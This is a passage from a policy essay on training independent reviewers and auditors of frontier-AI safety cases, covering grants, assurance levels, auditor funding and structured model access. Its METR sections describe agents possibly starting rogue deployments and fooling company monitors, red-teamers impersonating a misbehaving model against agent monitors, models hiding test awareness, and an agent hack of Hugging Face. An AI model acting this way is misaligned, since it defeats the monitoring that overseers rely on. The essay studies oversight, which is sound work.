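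Vague promises would remain a problem, and audits could encourage them, because a company that promises "appropriate testing" will pass more easily than one that promises a two-month trial. If auditors can only pass or fail each item, the vaguest frameworks could get the cleanest audits. Allowing auditors to report that a promise was too vague to test would make the vagueness visible to customers and legislators. The developer also chooses and pays the auditor, who may not want to lose the work.

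An auditor who finds that the water-plant company ran its eight-hour trial as promised has no duty to ask whether eight hours was enough. A developer could partly close this gap by promising in its framework to write a safety case before each release, because all three laws bind a developer to its own framework. An Illinois auditor could then check that the safety case exists and, if the framework also promises an outside review, that someone has tried to find fault with it.

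## The case for funding evaluation research and an auditing profession

Anyone checking a safety case for faults has to know what good evidence looks like. For the water-plant case, they need to know how long a realistic trial lasts, how often untrained people succeed without the model, and how many volunteers are needed to detect a difference. A developer has little reason to pay for this research, because its competitors could use the results for free. Grants can fund it, and can also train people who don't work for a developer.

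A virology test shows why evaluation research matters. In April 2025 OpenAI reported that its new model o3 had scored 59 per cent on the Virology Capabilities Test, which measures how well a model solves problems that come up in laboratory work with viruses. An older model, o1, had scored the same. OpenAI had asked the models to pick a single right answer from a list. SecureBio, which designed the test, later recommended a harder version in which the model has to find every right answer. On that version o3 scored 44 per cent and o1 scored 35. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) suggests that the models may have reached the ceiling of the easier version.

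A reviewer who had only OpenAI's figures might have concluded that o3 knew no more about dangerous viruses than o1 did. OpenAI could not have followed SecureBio's advice, because SecureBio had not yet published it. A mandate would not have helped, because a law can't make a company use a method that nobody has worked out.

Supporters of this route therefore dispute the practice premise. They think people can learn most of the skills needed to review a company's safety case before they review one, by designing tests, running them and criticising one another's methods.

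### What the grants have produced

In November 2023 Open Philanthropy, a large American grantmaker, invited proposals for tests of AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision. British and American government testers later used several of the resulting tests on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release. One was Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, the hardest of which take people days. So governments can get and use tests designed by others without a legal mandate.

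Open Philanthropy still thought the field too immature to do what governments expected of it. Its next call, due to close in April 2025, offered grants of $200,000 to $5 million. Open Philanthropy particularly wanted tests that could "rule in" a danger. A low score on many existing tests is some reassurance, but a high score does not show that the model could do serious harm. It also wanted tasks that would take leading experts days, because models quickly learn to solve easier ones.

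Hard tests can also soon become too easy for AI models. When the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath came out, the best models scored under 2 per cent, and o3 soon scored 25 per cent. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on the revised version of the benchmark's hardest tier, fourteen months after that tier's launch. A funder who pays for a test may get little more than a year's use from it, but the researchers' skill at building the next one should last longer.

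Developers pay for some of this research. The Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* began in October 2023 and has raised more than $10 million from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropists. The Forum's *Latest from the FMF* lists the 322-question virology test and about 1,000 prompts on bacterial weapons among the fund's early results. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all used versions of the virology test in spring 2025, so at least one grant soon changed what companies measure.

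The Forum was also funding a large laboratory study jointly with the nonprofit Sentinel Bio. The study had the same basic design as the water-plant trial, except that the novices would attempt a biological procedure. Biosafety and security experts would review the results before publication.

In December 2025 the AI Safety Fund gave more than $5 million to 11 groups, chosen from over 100 proposals (Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*). One of them, Nemesys Insights, will build a benchmark and run a human trial on "ICS", which presumably means industrial control systems, such as those that run water plants. Not all of the rejected proposals can have been good, but the field seems to be short of money more than of willing researchers. The whole fund is about an eighth of AISI's annual funding.

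AISI also supports outside researchers with grants and free software. Open Philanthropy encouraged its applicants to use Inspect, AISI's open-source program for running evaluations. Researchers who learn Inspect on a grant can use it at a company or a government institute. AISI has used outsiders' work in turn. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes a collection of model behaviours that can spoil a test, which AISI used to check how reliably automated monitors catch such behaviour.

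The British government's larger ambition is to create an assurance profession. Its 2025 roadmap promised a consortium to work towards one, a framework of the skills that assurance professionals would need, and the £11 million innovation fund. techUK, a trade association, says the consortium will also work out what information developers should give to those who check their systems. By June 2026 the consortium had divided its work, according to techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step*. BCS, the professional body for computing, leads on professional standards, while AISI and the National Physical Laboratory lead on measurement.

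That is progress in organisation rather than skill. The OECD's *UK AI Assurance Innovation Fund* (2026), updated in July, describes the fund's purpose, but the fund does not appear to have produced a published method yet. The roadmap mostly covers ordinary business uses of AI. For instance, UKAS, the national accreditation body, is preparing to accredit the firms that certify companies' AI management systems.

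### What STREAM and AEF-1 require

Researchers have also used their experience to write standards. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) consulted 23 experts for *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a checklist for how developers report tests of chemical and biological abilities. It has 28 criteria in six groups:

- what danger the test is relevant to, and which results would raise or settle the concern
- how the testers built and graded it
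- which version of the model they tested, with which safeguards, and how they tried to bring out its full ability
- the scores, with their uncertainty
- how people do on the same test, or another suitable comparison
- what the developer concludes, and what evidence would prove that conclusion wrong.

If a detail would help an attacker, the developer can show it to an independent body, such as a government institute, and publish that body's statement instead.

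Reed and colleagues applied the checklist to three of the most detailed model reports from the spring of 2025, all published before STREAM. They counted 23 criteria, because some are alternatives to each other. At least one report fully or partly met each of 16 criteria, but no report met the other seven. For example, none gave a sample question with its answer, or the result that would have changed the company's conclusion.

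In its report, Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with its own earlier models, so readers could easily have missed how the model performed against human experts. When Reed and colleagues added published expert scores, the model beat the experts on three of the six tests and was roughly level with them on the rest. The match is imperfect because the experts had taken the harder version of the virology test. Anyone with the published documents could make this comparison, and it is useful practice for a reviewer.

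STREAM measures only how well a company reports a test, so the water-plant company could score full marks for a trial that was far too short.

AEF-1 covers the evaluator's independence. The AI Evaluator Forum, which METR, RAND, SecureBio and five other groups founded in December 2025, recommends it as a starting point for contracts with developers. According to Brundage and colleagues, AEF-1 requires evaluators to disclose who they are, what they examined, what they could not see, and any limits on what they may publish. They must also disclose conflicts of interest, including financial dependence on the developer. Their pay can't depend on the result, and they choose their own methods and definition of success.

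METR already discloses much of this in its reviews of Anthropic. These disclosures help readers decide how much to trust a finding, though they can't make up for evidence the evaluator never saw.

### Four levels of assurance

Miles Brundage, formerly a policy researcher at OpenAI, launched a nonprofit called AVERI in January 2026. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage describes its goal as making outside audits of frontier AI "effective and universal". *Frontier AI Auditing*, which Brundage and colleagues released at the same time, proposes that private auditors use confidential information to check developers' claims and practices, and say publicly how much confidence their conclusions deserve.

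They want auditors to examine the whole company, because an accurate finding about one model can mislead people about the rest. An auditor might find that the water-plant company's public chat service has excellent filters, while an engineering firm uses a version of the same model without them. Thieves who stole the model could also use it without the filters.

An audit can have one of four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs. The costs are Brundage and colleagues' own very rough estimates.

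| Level and cost | What the auditor sees | What the auditor might conclude | What the auditor could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited: $300,000 to $600,000 | For weeks or a few months: several versions of one system, with its filters on or off, its written reasoning, and a few internal documents | In three weeks of testing, nothing suggested that the system reliably helps with new kinds of cyberattack | Abilities that take skill to bring out, undisclosed models, any deliberate concealment |
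| AAL-2, moderate: $1 million or more | For months: partial access to the workings of the main systems, unredacted safety cases, computing records, past incidents, staff in several departments | The company's tests give the results it reported, and it followed its own release rules | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample, sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high: several million dollars a year | For years: all models and training data, any relevant employee, internal messages about safety | The company has run no secret training above an agreed size | Tampered monitoring or hardware, collusion between several parties |
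| AAL-4, very high: several million dollars a year | Continuously: all of this, plus tamper-evident records, hardware checks and surprise inspections | The company is keeping to agreed limits, even if it is trying hard to cheat | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

At AAL-1, the auditor of the water-plant case would try out the model and mostly believe what the company said about its trial. At AAL-2, the auditor would read the volunteers' chat logs, repeat part of the trial, and ask staff whether an earlier trial had gone badly. AAL-2 auditors also verify most or all of a company's safety case, so these audits would give reviewers much of the practice that a mandate would.

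Brundage and colleagues count METR's review of Anthropic's pilot sabotage report among the first AAL-1 audits. They recommend AAL-1 for all frontier developers and AAL-2 soon for the leading ones, and expected AAL-2 to be feasible by mid-2026. METR's November study of Anthropic, which drew on much more private data than its earlier reviews, looks like a step toward AAL-2.

They did not think anyone could yet carry out an AAL-3 or AAL-4 audit. The main difficulty is that the auditor has to know that the company has left nothing out. One way to check is to account for all of the company's computing. Suppose its chips can perform 10^27 operations a month and the auditor can explain 98 per cent of them. The other 2 per cent is 2 × 10^25 operations a month, so in five months the company could secretly train a model using 10^26 operations, enough to count as a frontier model under New York law.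 An employee could also walk out with a model on a USB stick, and copying it would hardly show up in the computing records.

The information that would settle such doubts is often what the company most needs to protect. Zero-knowledge proofs are a partial answer because they let a company prove a statement about its data without revealing the data, but they still take too much computing for large models. Anthropic and AISI have tried another method, in which secure hardware hides the model from the evaluator and the test questions from the company, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

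AAL-3 and AAL-4 would also depend on automatic monitoring that alerts auditors when an earlier conclusion no longer holds, since a company can switch off a safeguard in seconds. Brundage and colleagues guessed that AAL-3 might be ready by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027, but only if large investments began soon.

### Accreditation and an auditor of auditors

Brundage and colleagues estimate that probably only a few hundred people work full-time on specialised safety evaluation of frontier AI, including 21 to 50 at METR and 15 to 20 at Apollo Research. Most of the 12,500 people in Britain's AI assurance market must therefore do other kinds of work.

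Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation scheme that would start with a basic qualification in AI systems, audit methods and ethics, with further certificates in subjects such as biosecurity or the control of untrustworthy models. They particularly want to train academics, from graduate students to professors, many of whom already have the technical skills. People without the qualification could still do limited technical work on an audit and learn from it. Organisations could earn accreditation through their qualified staff and quality controls.

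They also want a body to supervise the auditors, modelled on the PCAOB, which the United States set up after Enron collapsed to oversee the auditors of public companies. It would be a nonprofit, so that it could pay more than the government does, but a government would approve its standards. It could inspect auditors, fine them and take away their accreditation. Several governments would appoint its board, and many of the members would come from outside both AI and auditing, to make it harder for any one interest to control the body.

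This body could give auditors feedback on their judgement, which reviewers of AI safety seldom get. It could have a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access, then compare the conclusions. If one auditor passes the water-plant case and the other fails it, at least one of them has misjudged it. Agreement would be less informative, because auditors who took the same course may overlook the same hazard.

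Setting up such a body would probably require legislation, which would take time. Brundage and colleagues suggest that in the meantime, donors, companies, investors and insurers pay for public reports on the number and quality of audits.

### Whether research on tests teaches judgement

People who build benchmarks, like government testers, mostly practise measurement, and the grants so far do little to teach them to judge a safety case. Judging by their titles, the 11 projects in the Forum's second round are about monitors, benchmarks and experiments, and none is about reviewing a whole safety argument. The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) gives outside evaluators guidance only on automated tests. It comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union.

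Funders could easily pay for that kind of practice too. The outside review of Google DeepMind's safety case took four person-months. If a reviewer costs $300,000 a year, a review of that length costs $100,000, so the smallest grant in Open Philanthropy's range would pay for two. A funder could give the same published case to two teams and ask them to explain their disagreements. It could also pay a third team to plant errors in a copy and count how many the reviewers find. This would be better practice than most reviewers get now, and no developer would need to cooperate.

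Funders would still need developers to keep publishing safety cases, or reviewers would have only sketches to practise on. Funders also can't buy access to unreleased models. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes that developers decide who gets access and in what form. A group that hopes to test a developer's next model therefore has a reason to soften its criticism of the last one.

### Who pays the auditor

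An audit firm that wants to keep its clients has a similar reason to be lenient. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) points out that developers control the terms whether they invite an evaluator or pay one. Brundage and colleagues cite the accounting scandals at Enron and Wirecard as warnings. They would bar lead auditors from owning shares in the companies they audit, require a waiting period before people move between an audit firm and a company it audits, and separate auditing from consulting. But they admit that making the fee independent of the result is not enough, because the auditor may still hope for next year's contract.

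In other fields, a common rule is that no client should provide more than 10 or 15 per cent of an audit firm's income. This would be hard to follow with so few frontier developers. A firm that audited five of them at AAL-2, for $1 million each, would need a total income of at least about $6.7 million to stay within the 15 per cent limit. It would have to earn the other $1.7 million from other clients, not by advising the same five companies. Brundage and colleagues suggest that the limit may have to be higher for AI.

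It would be better if someone other than the audited company paid the auditor, and at AAL-3 Brundage and colleagues would require this. They think insurers deserve particular attention because an insurer loses money if it relies on a lenient auditor. This incentive works for ordinary accidents, but if a policy pays out at most $500 million, the insurer loses the same amount in a $1 billion disaster as in a $100 billion one, so it has little reason to pay for a closer look at the worst risks.

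An article in Tech Policy Press argues that philanthropy is too unpredictable to support independent assessment, and proposes that frontier developers pay into a common fund, starting with the Frontier Model Forum's founding members. An auditor would then not depend on any single client. However, the Forum is the developers' own organisation, and they could cut their contributions if the audits embarrassed them. Philanthropy is not fully independent of the industry either. The Decoder reports that AVERI had raised $7.5 million of its $13 million target, including some from employees of leading AI companies.

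A compulsory levy would be harder to withdraw. New York counts a developer as large at $500 million in annual revenue, and a levy of 0.2 per cent on that amount would raise $1 million, roughly the price of an AAL-2 audit. A regulator could collect the money and choose the auditor. In early 2026 Brundage and colleagues recommended no particular way of paying auditors, because there was so little evidence on the alternatives, but they wanted progress by the end of the year. Instead, AI companies pledged in December to hire auditors themselves, and Illinois will let developers choose and pay theirs from 2028.

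## Whether structured model access creates independent experts

Even an auditor whom no developer pays needs a developer's permission to test an unreleased model or interview the people who trained it. Supporters of structured access hope developers will give enough outsiders this permission. Some of those outsiders would then come to know frontier models almost as well as the developers do, while working for somebody else. They could find out what a developer would not volunteer, so a legal duty would matter less.

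Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, cite early proposals for structured access by Shevlane in 2022 and by Bucknall and Trager in 2023. Under these proposals, outsiders would study a model through an interface that shows them more than customers see, but would never get a copy of it. Stephen Casper and colleagues then argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that auditors miss too much if they can only question a model and read its answers. They wanted auditors to see the model's inner workings and information about how the company built it.

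### What each kind of access lets an outsider check

Anyone with an account can use the public interface, so an outsider could repeat the water-plant trial with new volunteers or check whether the filters stop obvious requests for help with hacking. Skill in this kind of testing is unusually transferable. According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), an auditor can reuse such a test after a developer redesigns its model, because the test depends only on the model's inputs and outputs.

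A refusal can hide a dangerous ability, and companies limit how many requests a user can send. If a model produces a working attack once in 200 attempts, a tester needs about 600 attempts to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one (1 − 0.995^600 ≈ 0.95).

A version without safeguards lets the outsider measure the ability itself. Running the same attacks on both versions also shows what share the filters stop, which was one of the numbers missing from the earlier estimate of yearly break-ins.

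An outsider who can also read the model's reasoning can often tell why it failed. The model may have lacked the knowledge to attack the plant, or it may have withheld that knowledge. The reasoning may also show that the model detected the test, although METR's dispute with Anthropic over Opus 4 was about a model that might not mention this in its reasoning. Because models can detect tests, Apollo Research (2026), an evaluator of frontier models, also wants access to their internals.

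A model's internals include its weights, the numbers set in training, and its activations, the numbers it computes while producing an answer. Partial access might show only the probability the model assigned to each possible next word. A tester could use those probabilities to estimate the chance of a rare answer from far fewer attempts. With full access, the tester could train the model further to see what someone who stole it could make it do.

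Deeper access does not help equally with everything. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained small neural networks to act as auditors. They varied how far into a model each auditor could see, how many queries it could make and how large it was, then measured how well it did three jobs:

- **Catching a cheating developer.** The developer sometimes reported the model's response to a different input from the one the auditor had sent. Access to the internals was decisive here.
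- **Detecting lies by four large language models.** Seeing one layer of the model's calculations gave most of the benefit. When the auditors met kinds of lie they had not trained on, still deeper access did not always help, but a larger auditor did.
- **Measuring whether a model treated two groups differently.** More queries and computing helped more than seeing inside the model.

The researchers had built the small models used in two of the three jobs and knew the right answers in all three, so an audit of a frontier model might turn out differently. Still, the result is encouraging for anyone who wants more experts, because a developer can give hundreds of researchers extra queries and computing with much less risk to its secrets than if it gave them access to the internals of its best model. Researchers can also study the internals of models with downloadable weights without asking permission.

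Structured model access doesn't let outsiders practise on company records, and many claims in a safety case are about the company. Querying a model can't establish whether the company left certain hacking material out of the training data, or whether an earlier trial went badly. An outsider needs training records, logs and internal test results, and has to ask staff about whatever nobody wrote down. Working with this evidence is probably the best preparation for reviewing a whole safety case, but Brundage and colleagues reported in January 2026 that developers gave very little access to source code, training data or internal test results.

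Reviewers also need time. Charnock and colleagues note that AISI and Apollo Research had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5. The longest arrangements they describe give evaluators more than 20 working days, enough time to design tests for that model and rerun any that go wrong. The EU's Code of Practice calls for "appropriate" access without defining the term, so Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access, ranging from querying the model with minimal information to full access to its internals with comprehensive information.

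### The Frontier Risk Report

METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026 is the best evidence that developers will grant deep access without a law. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. METR wanted to know whether the AI agents working inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without any person's knowledge or permission. The assessment covered 16 February to 16 March, and METR describes roughly these steps:

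1. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the raw chain of thought. It also supplied non-public information about what the model could do, how the company used and monitored AI, and how fast its progress was.
2. METR tested the models and combined the results with what the companies had told it and with public research.
3. METR wrote a private report for each company, which then decided what non-public information METR could disclose.
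4. METR wrote a public report on all four. The companies saw a draft a week before publication but had no right to approve it.

METR concluded that the agents could plausibly have started small rogue deployments but could not have made them very hard to shut down. It also concluded that the companies' monitoring caught many problems but could be fooled.

An outsider testing only public models could not have reached the reassuring half of that conclusion, because a company might have had a more capable model in-house. METR says the depth of its access let it put a limit on the risk without the caveats its earlier projects needed. It also assessed companies instead of single releases, so it can repeat the exercise without waiting for a model launch, and it tentatively planned to do so in late 2026.

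Some of METR's staff have learnt by working inside the companies. One researcher spent three weeks at Anthropic playing a misbehaving model and trying to get past the software that monitors the company's agents. In October, METR published the results of a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI, carried out by a METR employee and someone from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. METR's *Updates* lists new vulnerabilities from both exercises. The work gave METR's staff practice at finding hazards a developer had missed, which they had got little of from reading Anthropic's risk reports.

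METR openly describes the concessions it made to get this access. Any company could leave silently until it approved the release of its information. The four named companies stayed, but readers would not know if a fifth had joined and left. Companies could also redact or anonymise their information, and METR mentioned this only if it judged the redactions highly relevant to its conclusions about risk.

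METR says its need for good working relationships affected its judgement calls too. It seldom objected to redactions and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. It left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its assessment.

METR stands by its conclusions, and a careful editor might have cut a weak, marginal claim anyway. The missing comparisons between companies are a bigger loss, because if one company's monitoring was much worse than another's, its engineers and anyone learning to review such systems would have gained a lot from knowing it.

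### Money, access and careers

People who call a reviewer independent may be thinking of who pays the reviewer, who controls access to the model, or where the reviewer used to work and might work next. A reviewer can be independent in one of these ways but not in another.

METR is well funded. It relies on donations and says it takes no funding from frontier developers, though it discloses that several have given it free use of their models. In the six months to August 2026, it raised commitments of around $71 million. At $400,000 per evaluator per year, the figure used earlier for government testers, that would pay nearly 180 evaluators for a year.

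In September Anthropic chose Accenture, a consulting firm, to supply "embedded" evaluators, who work inside Anthropic with access comparable to an employee's. They can observe a model during training and question the people who build it. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Together that is at least $400 million a year, enough for 1,000 evaluators at the same rate. Brundage and colleagues counted only a few hundred specialists in the field.

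Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic is paying for its own evaluation and admits that pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic also states in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators should own no shares in the developer and should not depend on it. Accenture as a whole can probably do without one client, but its evaluation team may feel less secure.

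METR's weak point is its lack of control over access. After OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July, three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices conducting the only outside investigation. That is eighteen person-days, less than a quarter of the time outsiders spent on Google DeepMind's safety case. Goyal and colleagues report that the investigators had to keep to seven questions agreed in advance, could not query the main model involved, and had to let OpenAI redact any non-public information.

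METR had asked for much more. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR thought investigators should be able to run every model involved, reproduce the behaviour, read complete transcripts and interview staff. It acknowledged that this could take months and that a narrower investigation could establish the basic facts sooner. The narrower investigation was therefore worth having. But Holz points out in *Who checks what AI can do?* that people outside the laboratories had no way to discover, reproduce or verify what had happened in such incidents, and eighteen person-days on the developer's terms did little to change that.

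Developers have also tried to control what evaluators publish. In September, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both promised evaluators editorial independence. The following month, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) cited two people familiar with the talks who said both companies had sought significant control over publication to protect trade secrets. A third source said this is hard to resolve because the information a company most wants to keep secret can be what readers need to judge the risk.

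The companies' positions differed. Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it has worked with before choose their own methods and decide what to publish, but that it reserves the right to approve reports from new firms that are still getting to know its models. OpenAI denied wanting approval over entire reports and said reviewers could disclose when it had made large cuts. Stan (2026), in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, adds that Anthropic's talks with some reviewers seemed to have moved on by 8 October. Anthropic's rule is understandable, but it gives less freedom to new evaluators, whom the field most needs to attract.

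The evidence on careers is mostly anecdotal, and nobody seems to have counted how many people move in each direction between AI companies and evaluators. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that an Anthropic employee recently left for METR. Curi also reports that one of the lead investigators of the Hugging Face hack is married to Paul Christiano, who has joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR says Christiano joined after the investigation had ended. Some White House officials and AI executives think the existing evaluators are too close to the companies.

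Such moves can help as well as harm. Someone who has worked at a developer knows which records to ask for, and may have left because of a disagreement. Tom Cunningham, a data scientist now at METR, reportedly quit OpenAI in a dispute over whether it was holding back unflattering economic research, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light*. But an evaluator who hopes to be hired by a developer may go easy on it. METR's base salaries compete with those of the top laboratories, according to its *Careers* page, which can reduce that temptation.

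In an exchange about *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad*, one commenter argues that financial regulators also hire from the industry they police, because expertise is rare. The commenter thinks evaluators' fear of losing access is a better reason for concern than their personal connections. METR's own account supports this, since METR takes no money from the companies but attributed its concessions to the need for good relationships with them.

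### The OpenAI dismissals

Staff interviews are useful only if employees feel free to talk. On 1 October 2026 the public learnt that OpenAI had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026), the Wall Street Journal broke the story and reported an allegation that the three had passed confidential material to an outside AI safety organisation.

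ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports both sides of the dispute. OpenAI said an investigation found that the researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but did not explain what the researchers had done.

The researchers deny that they mishandled information. Korbak says OpenAI attributed the firing to how Korbak had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face hack. Korbak replied that "talking to METR" was the job, and says OpenAI gave no further details. Balesni had been working with other companies to ensure that AI systems can still be monitored. The researchers' open letter says Balesni took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material, and Balesni believes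 OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

Without seeing what the researchers shared, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI enforced a rule that any company would need before letting evaluators in, or punished people for cooperating with an evaluator it had invited. Either way, other employees now have a reason to be careful about what they tell METR. In their letter, the researchers say former colleagues have become afraid to speak, and urge OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside monitors in.

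Unrehearsed answers are among the main things an interview adds to a document. When METR reviewed Anthropic's pilot report, it asked to speak to employees who had not seen the company's official answers, but an employee who fears dismissal will give the official answer. Developers and evaluators could reduce this problem by agreeing in writing, before an assessment starts, on what staff may discuss, and by protecting anyone who keeps to that agreement.

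### How the pool could grow

The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Under the radar?* (2024) found that evaluators without existing ties to a company had limited access to its models. This can shut out newcomers, who need experience or contacts to get access but can't gain that experience without it.

Ordinary arrangements give researchers little access to models. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding third-party AI research* reviews the policies of seven major AI companies and notes that researchers need accounts, which the companies can restrict. Many companies also block requests that could expose a safety problem. An automated filter can't easily distinguish a researcher who asks a model how to attack a water plant from someone who wants to attack one.

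Secrecy also limits how many people learn from the access developers grant. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) explains that only the researchers directly involved know about unreleased models, and that they discuss them by codename. This is sensible, but their colleagues may learn nothing from the work. METR also disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys to public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they got no sensitive information. A five-person university group would struggle to match METR's precautions.

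Some rules that companies are considering would make the problem worse. Reuters reports that they have discussed having their own employees watch embedded evaluators at work, and barring an evaluator from working inside two developers at once. Charnock and colleagues describe the underlying worry that a reviewer could unintentionally carry know-how from one company to another. But reviewers develop transferable skill by comparing companies. For example, a reviewer who has seen how three companies monitor AI agents can notice what is missing from a fourth company's approach.

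Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, raises a more basic objection in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). Cotra argues that it is too early to talk of "verifying" and "auditing" when there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. Cotra wants the evidence itself to be public, because a field can't develop standards from opaque judgements. If Cotra is right, even a large number of embedded evaluators would add little to what people outside their companies know if their findings stayed confidential.

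Goyal and colleagues contrast a small group of embedded evaluators who see nearly everything with a large body of more independent auditors who see much less. A country that wants more experts needs both, along with a way for people to move from the second group to the first. Most beginners don't need the newest model. A developer could give universities an older model without its safeguards and let them see its raw reasoning and internals. It could also provide a computing budget and the records from one past release decision. The older model's secrets would be worth less, and students could compare their judgement with what happened after the release. The best students could join an embedded team at one company for a year and then move to a team at another.

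Somebody other than the developer would have to choose the reviewers, using published criteria that a newcomer without industry connections could meet. Reviewers would also need to be free to say what they could not see, and a company that pulled out would have to accept a public notice of its withdrawal. Developers could grant all of this by contract. A contract lasting two or three years would be especially useful, because a reviewer who published a harsh report in the first year would still get to examine the next model.

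## Whether review without legal consequences teaches transferable skill

A reviewer with a secure contract could examine models for years without ever deciding whether a company may release one. If a legislature then required safety cases and hired that reviewer, how much of their skill would carry over?

Nearly all of the skill learned in review without legal consequences may transfer to compulsory review, because an argument's flaws don't depend on the law. Someone who notices that a survey's lowest option is "less than 50 per cent", as METR did, would notice it in a compulsory report too. The calculation that twenty failed break-ins are compatible with a true success rate of 14 per cent is also the same in both settings.

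But legal force changes the reviewer's job. A company whose release depends on the reviewer will have its lawyers read everything first, so the reviewer has to be better at noticing what is missing. The company will also dispute findings harder. If the eight-hour limit in the water-plant trial could cost it a quarter's revenue, it will hire a statistician to argue that eight hours is enough. And the reviewer has to say yes or no, whereas an adviser can accept a conclusion while calling the argument for it inadequate.

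These two views are mostly about different tasks, and both could be right. They also share the assumption that people who review safety cases get better at it.

### When experience produces skill

Daniel Kahneman is known for showing how often experts' intuitions are wrong, and Gary Klein for studying experts, such as fire commanders, whose intuitions are often right. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they tried to work out when each of them was right and found that they mostly agreed. They concluded that people develop reliable intuitions if their environment contains valid cues to what will happen and they can learn those cues through long practice with rapid, unequivocal feedback. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, likewise hold that experience teaches only when it provides immediate, accurate feedback.

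Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions. Some could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before the blood tests came back positive. They couldn't explain how at first, but researchers identified the signs they were using, and other nurses now learn them. Stock pickers don't meet the first condition, because the price already reflects any public information that would help.

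As a young man in the Israeli army, Kahneman learned that confidence in a judgment is weak evidence that it is right. He assessed candidates for officer training and felt that he understood each one and could predict how they would do. Statistics from the training school showed that the assessments were almost worthless, but he still felt that he understood each candidate.

AI safety review does badly on both conditions. The cues change with each generation of models, and a sign of trouble in one may mean nothing in the next. The feedback is worse. Suppose a reviewer passes 20 safety cases a year, and 4 of them should have failed. If each of those has a 1 per cent chance of leading to a visible disaster, the reviewer can expect

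4 × 0.01 = 0.04 disasters a year,

or one every 25 years. A much better reviewer, who wrongly passes only one case a year, can expect one disaster a century. Neither will learn from experience which of them is better.

A mandate would not solve this problem, and in one respect it would make it worse. If a regulator refuses a release, nobody finds out whether the model would have been safe. If a developer releases a model despite an outsider's objection, the outsider can watch what happens, although a year without incidents is weak evidence that the objection was wrong. Courts give regulators feedback, but mainly on whether a decision was lawful and properly reasoned.

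Kahneman and Klein wrote about intuition, but much of safety case review is slow analysis that someone else can check. Reviewers should use analysis where they can. In a 1969 study, experts on research methods, including two who had written statistics textbooks, chose the wrong sample sizes when they trusted their intuition. A reviewer who wants to know whether twenty volunteers are enough should calculate the sample size needed. But a reviewer can't use a formula to judge whether a list of hazards looks complete or whether an engineer's answer was evasive.

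Reviewers may also feel surer of these judgements than they should. According to Kahneman and Klein, people's confidence often depends on how consistent their information is rather than how good it is, and skilled people write safety cases to be consistent.

Skill at one part of a job also doesn't guarantee skill at another. Kahneman and Klein call this "fractionated expertise" and think it is normal. Their example is auditors, who may be good with hard figures, such as the money customers owe, but much worse at recognising signs of fraud. An AI reviewer could similarly be excellent at checking a company's statistics but poor at noticing that the company has left out a failed trial.

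Even without a law, reviewers can still get prompt feedback on narrower matters. SecureBio received early access to OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October 2026. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes tests of versions of the model with different safeguards. An early version without the separate filters around the model rarely refused requests in a test about evading biological screening. The testers reported their preliminary findings on 30 October and received updated versions on 6 November, one of which refused every request. Versions with all the normal safeguards had refused throughout, so the flaw was in a second line of defence.

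Within two weeks, the testers learnt that they had found a real problem and that the developer could fix it. A test of that length could not have shown them whether the whole set of safeguards was good enough for release.

Klein's "premortem" is another useful exercise. A team imagines that its plan has ended in disaster, and everyone takes two minutes to write down why. Before reading the developer's list of hazards, reviewers could imagine that attackers have used the model to shut down a water plant a year after the model's release, and write down how it happened. This gives them practice at finding hazards, but no feedback on which of their ideas are right.

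### Optional reviews of nuclear reactors

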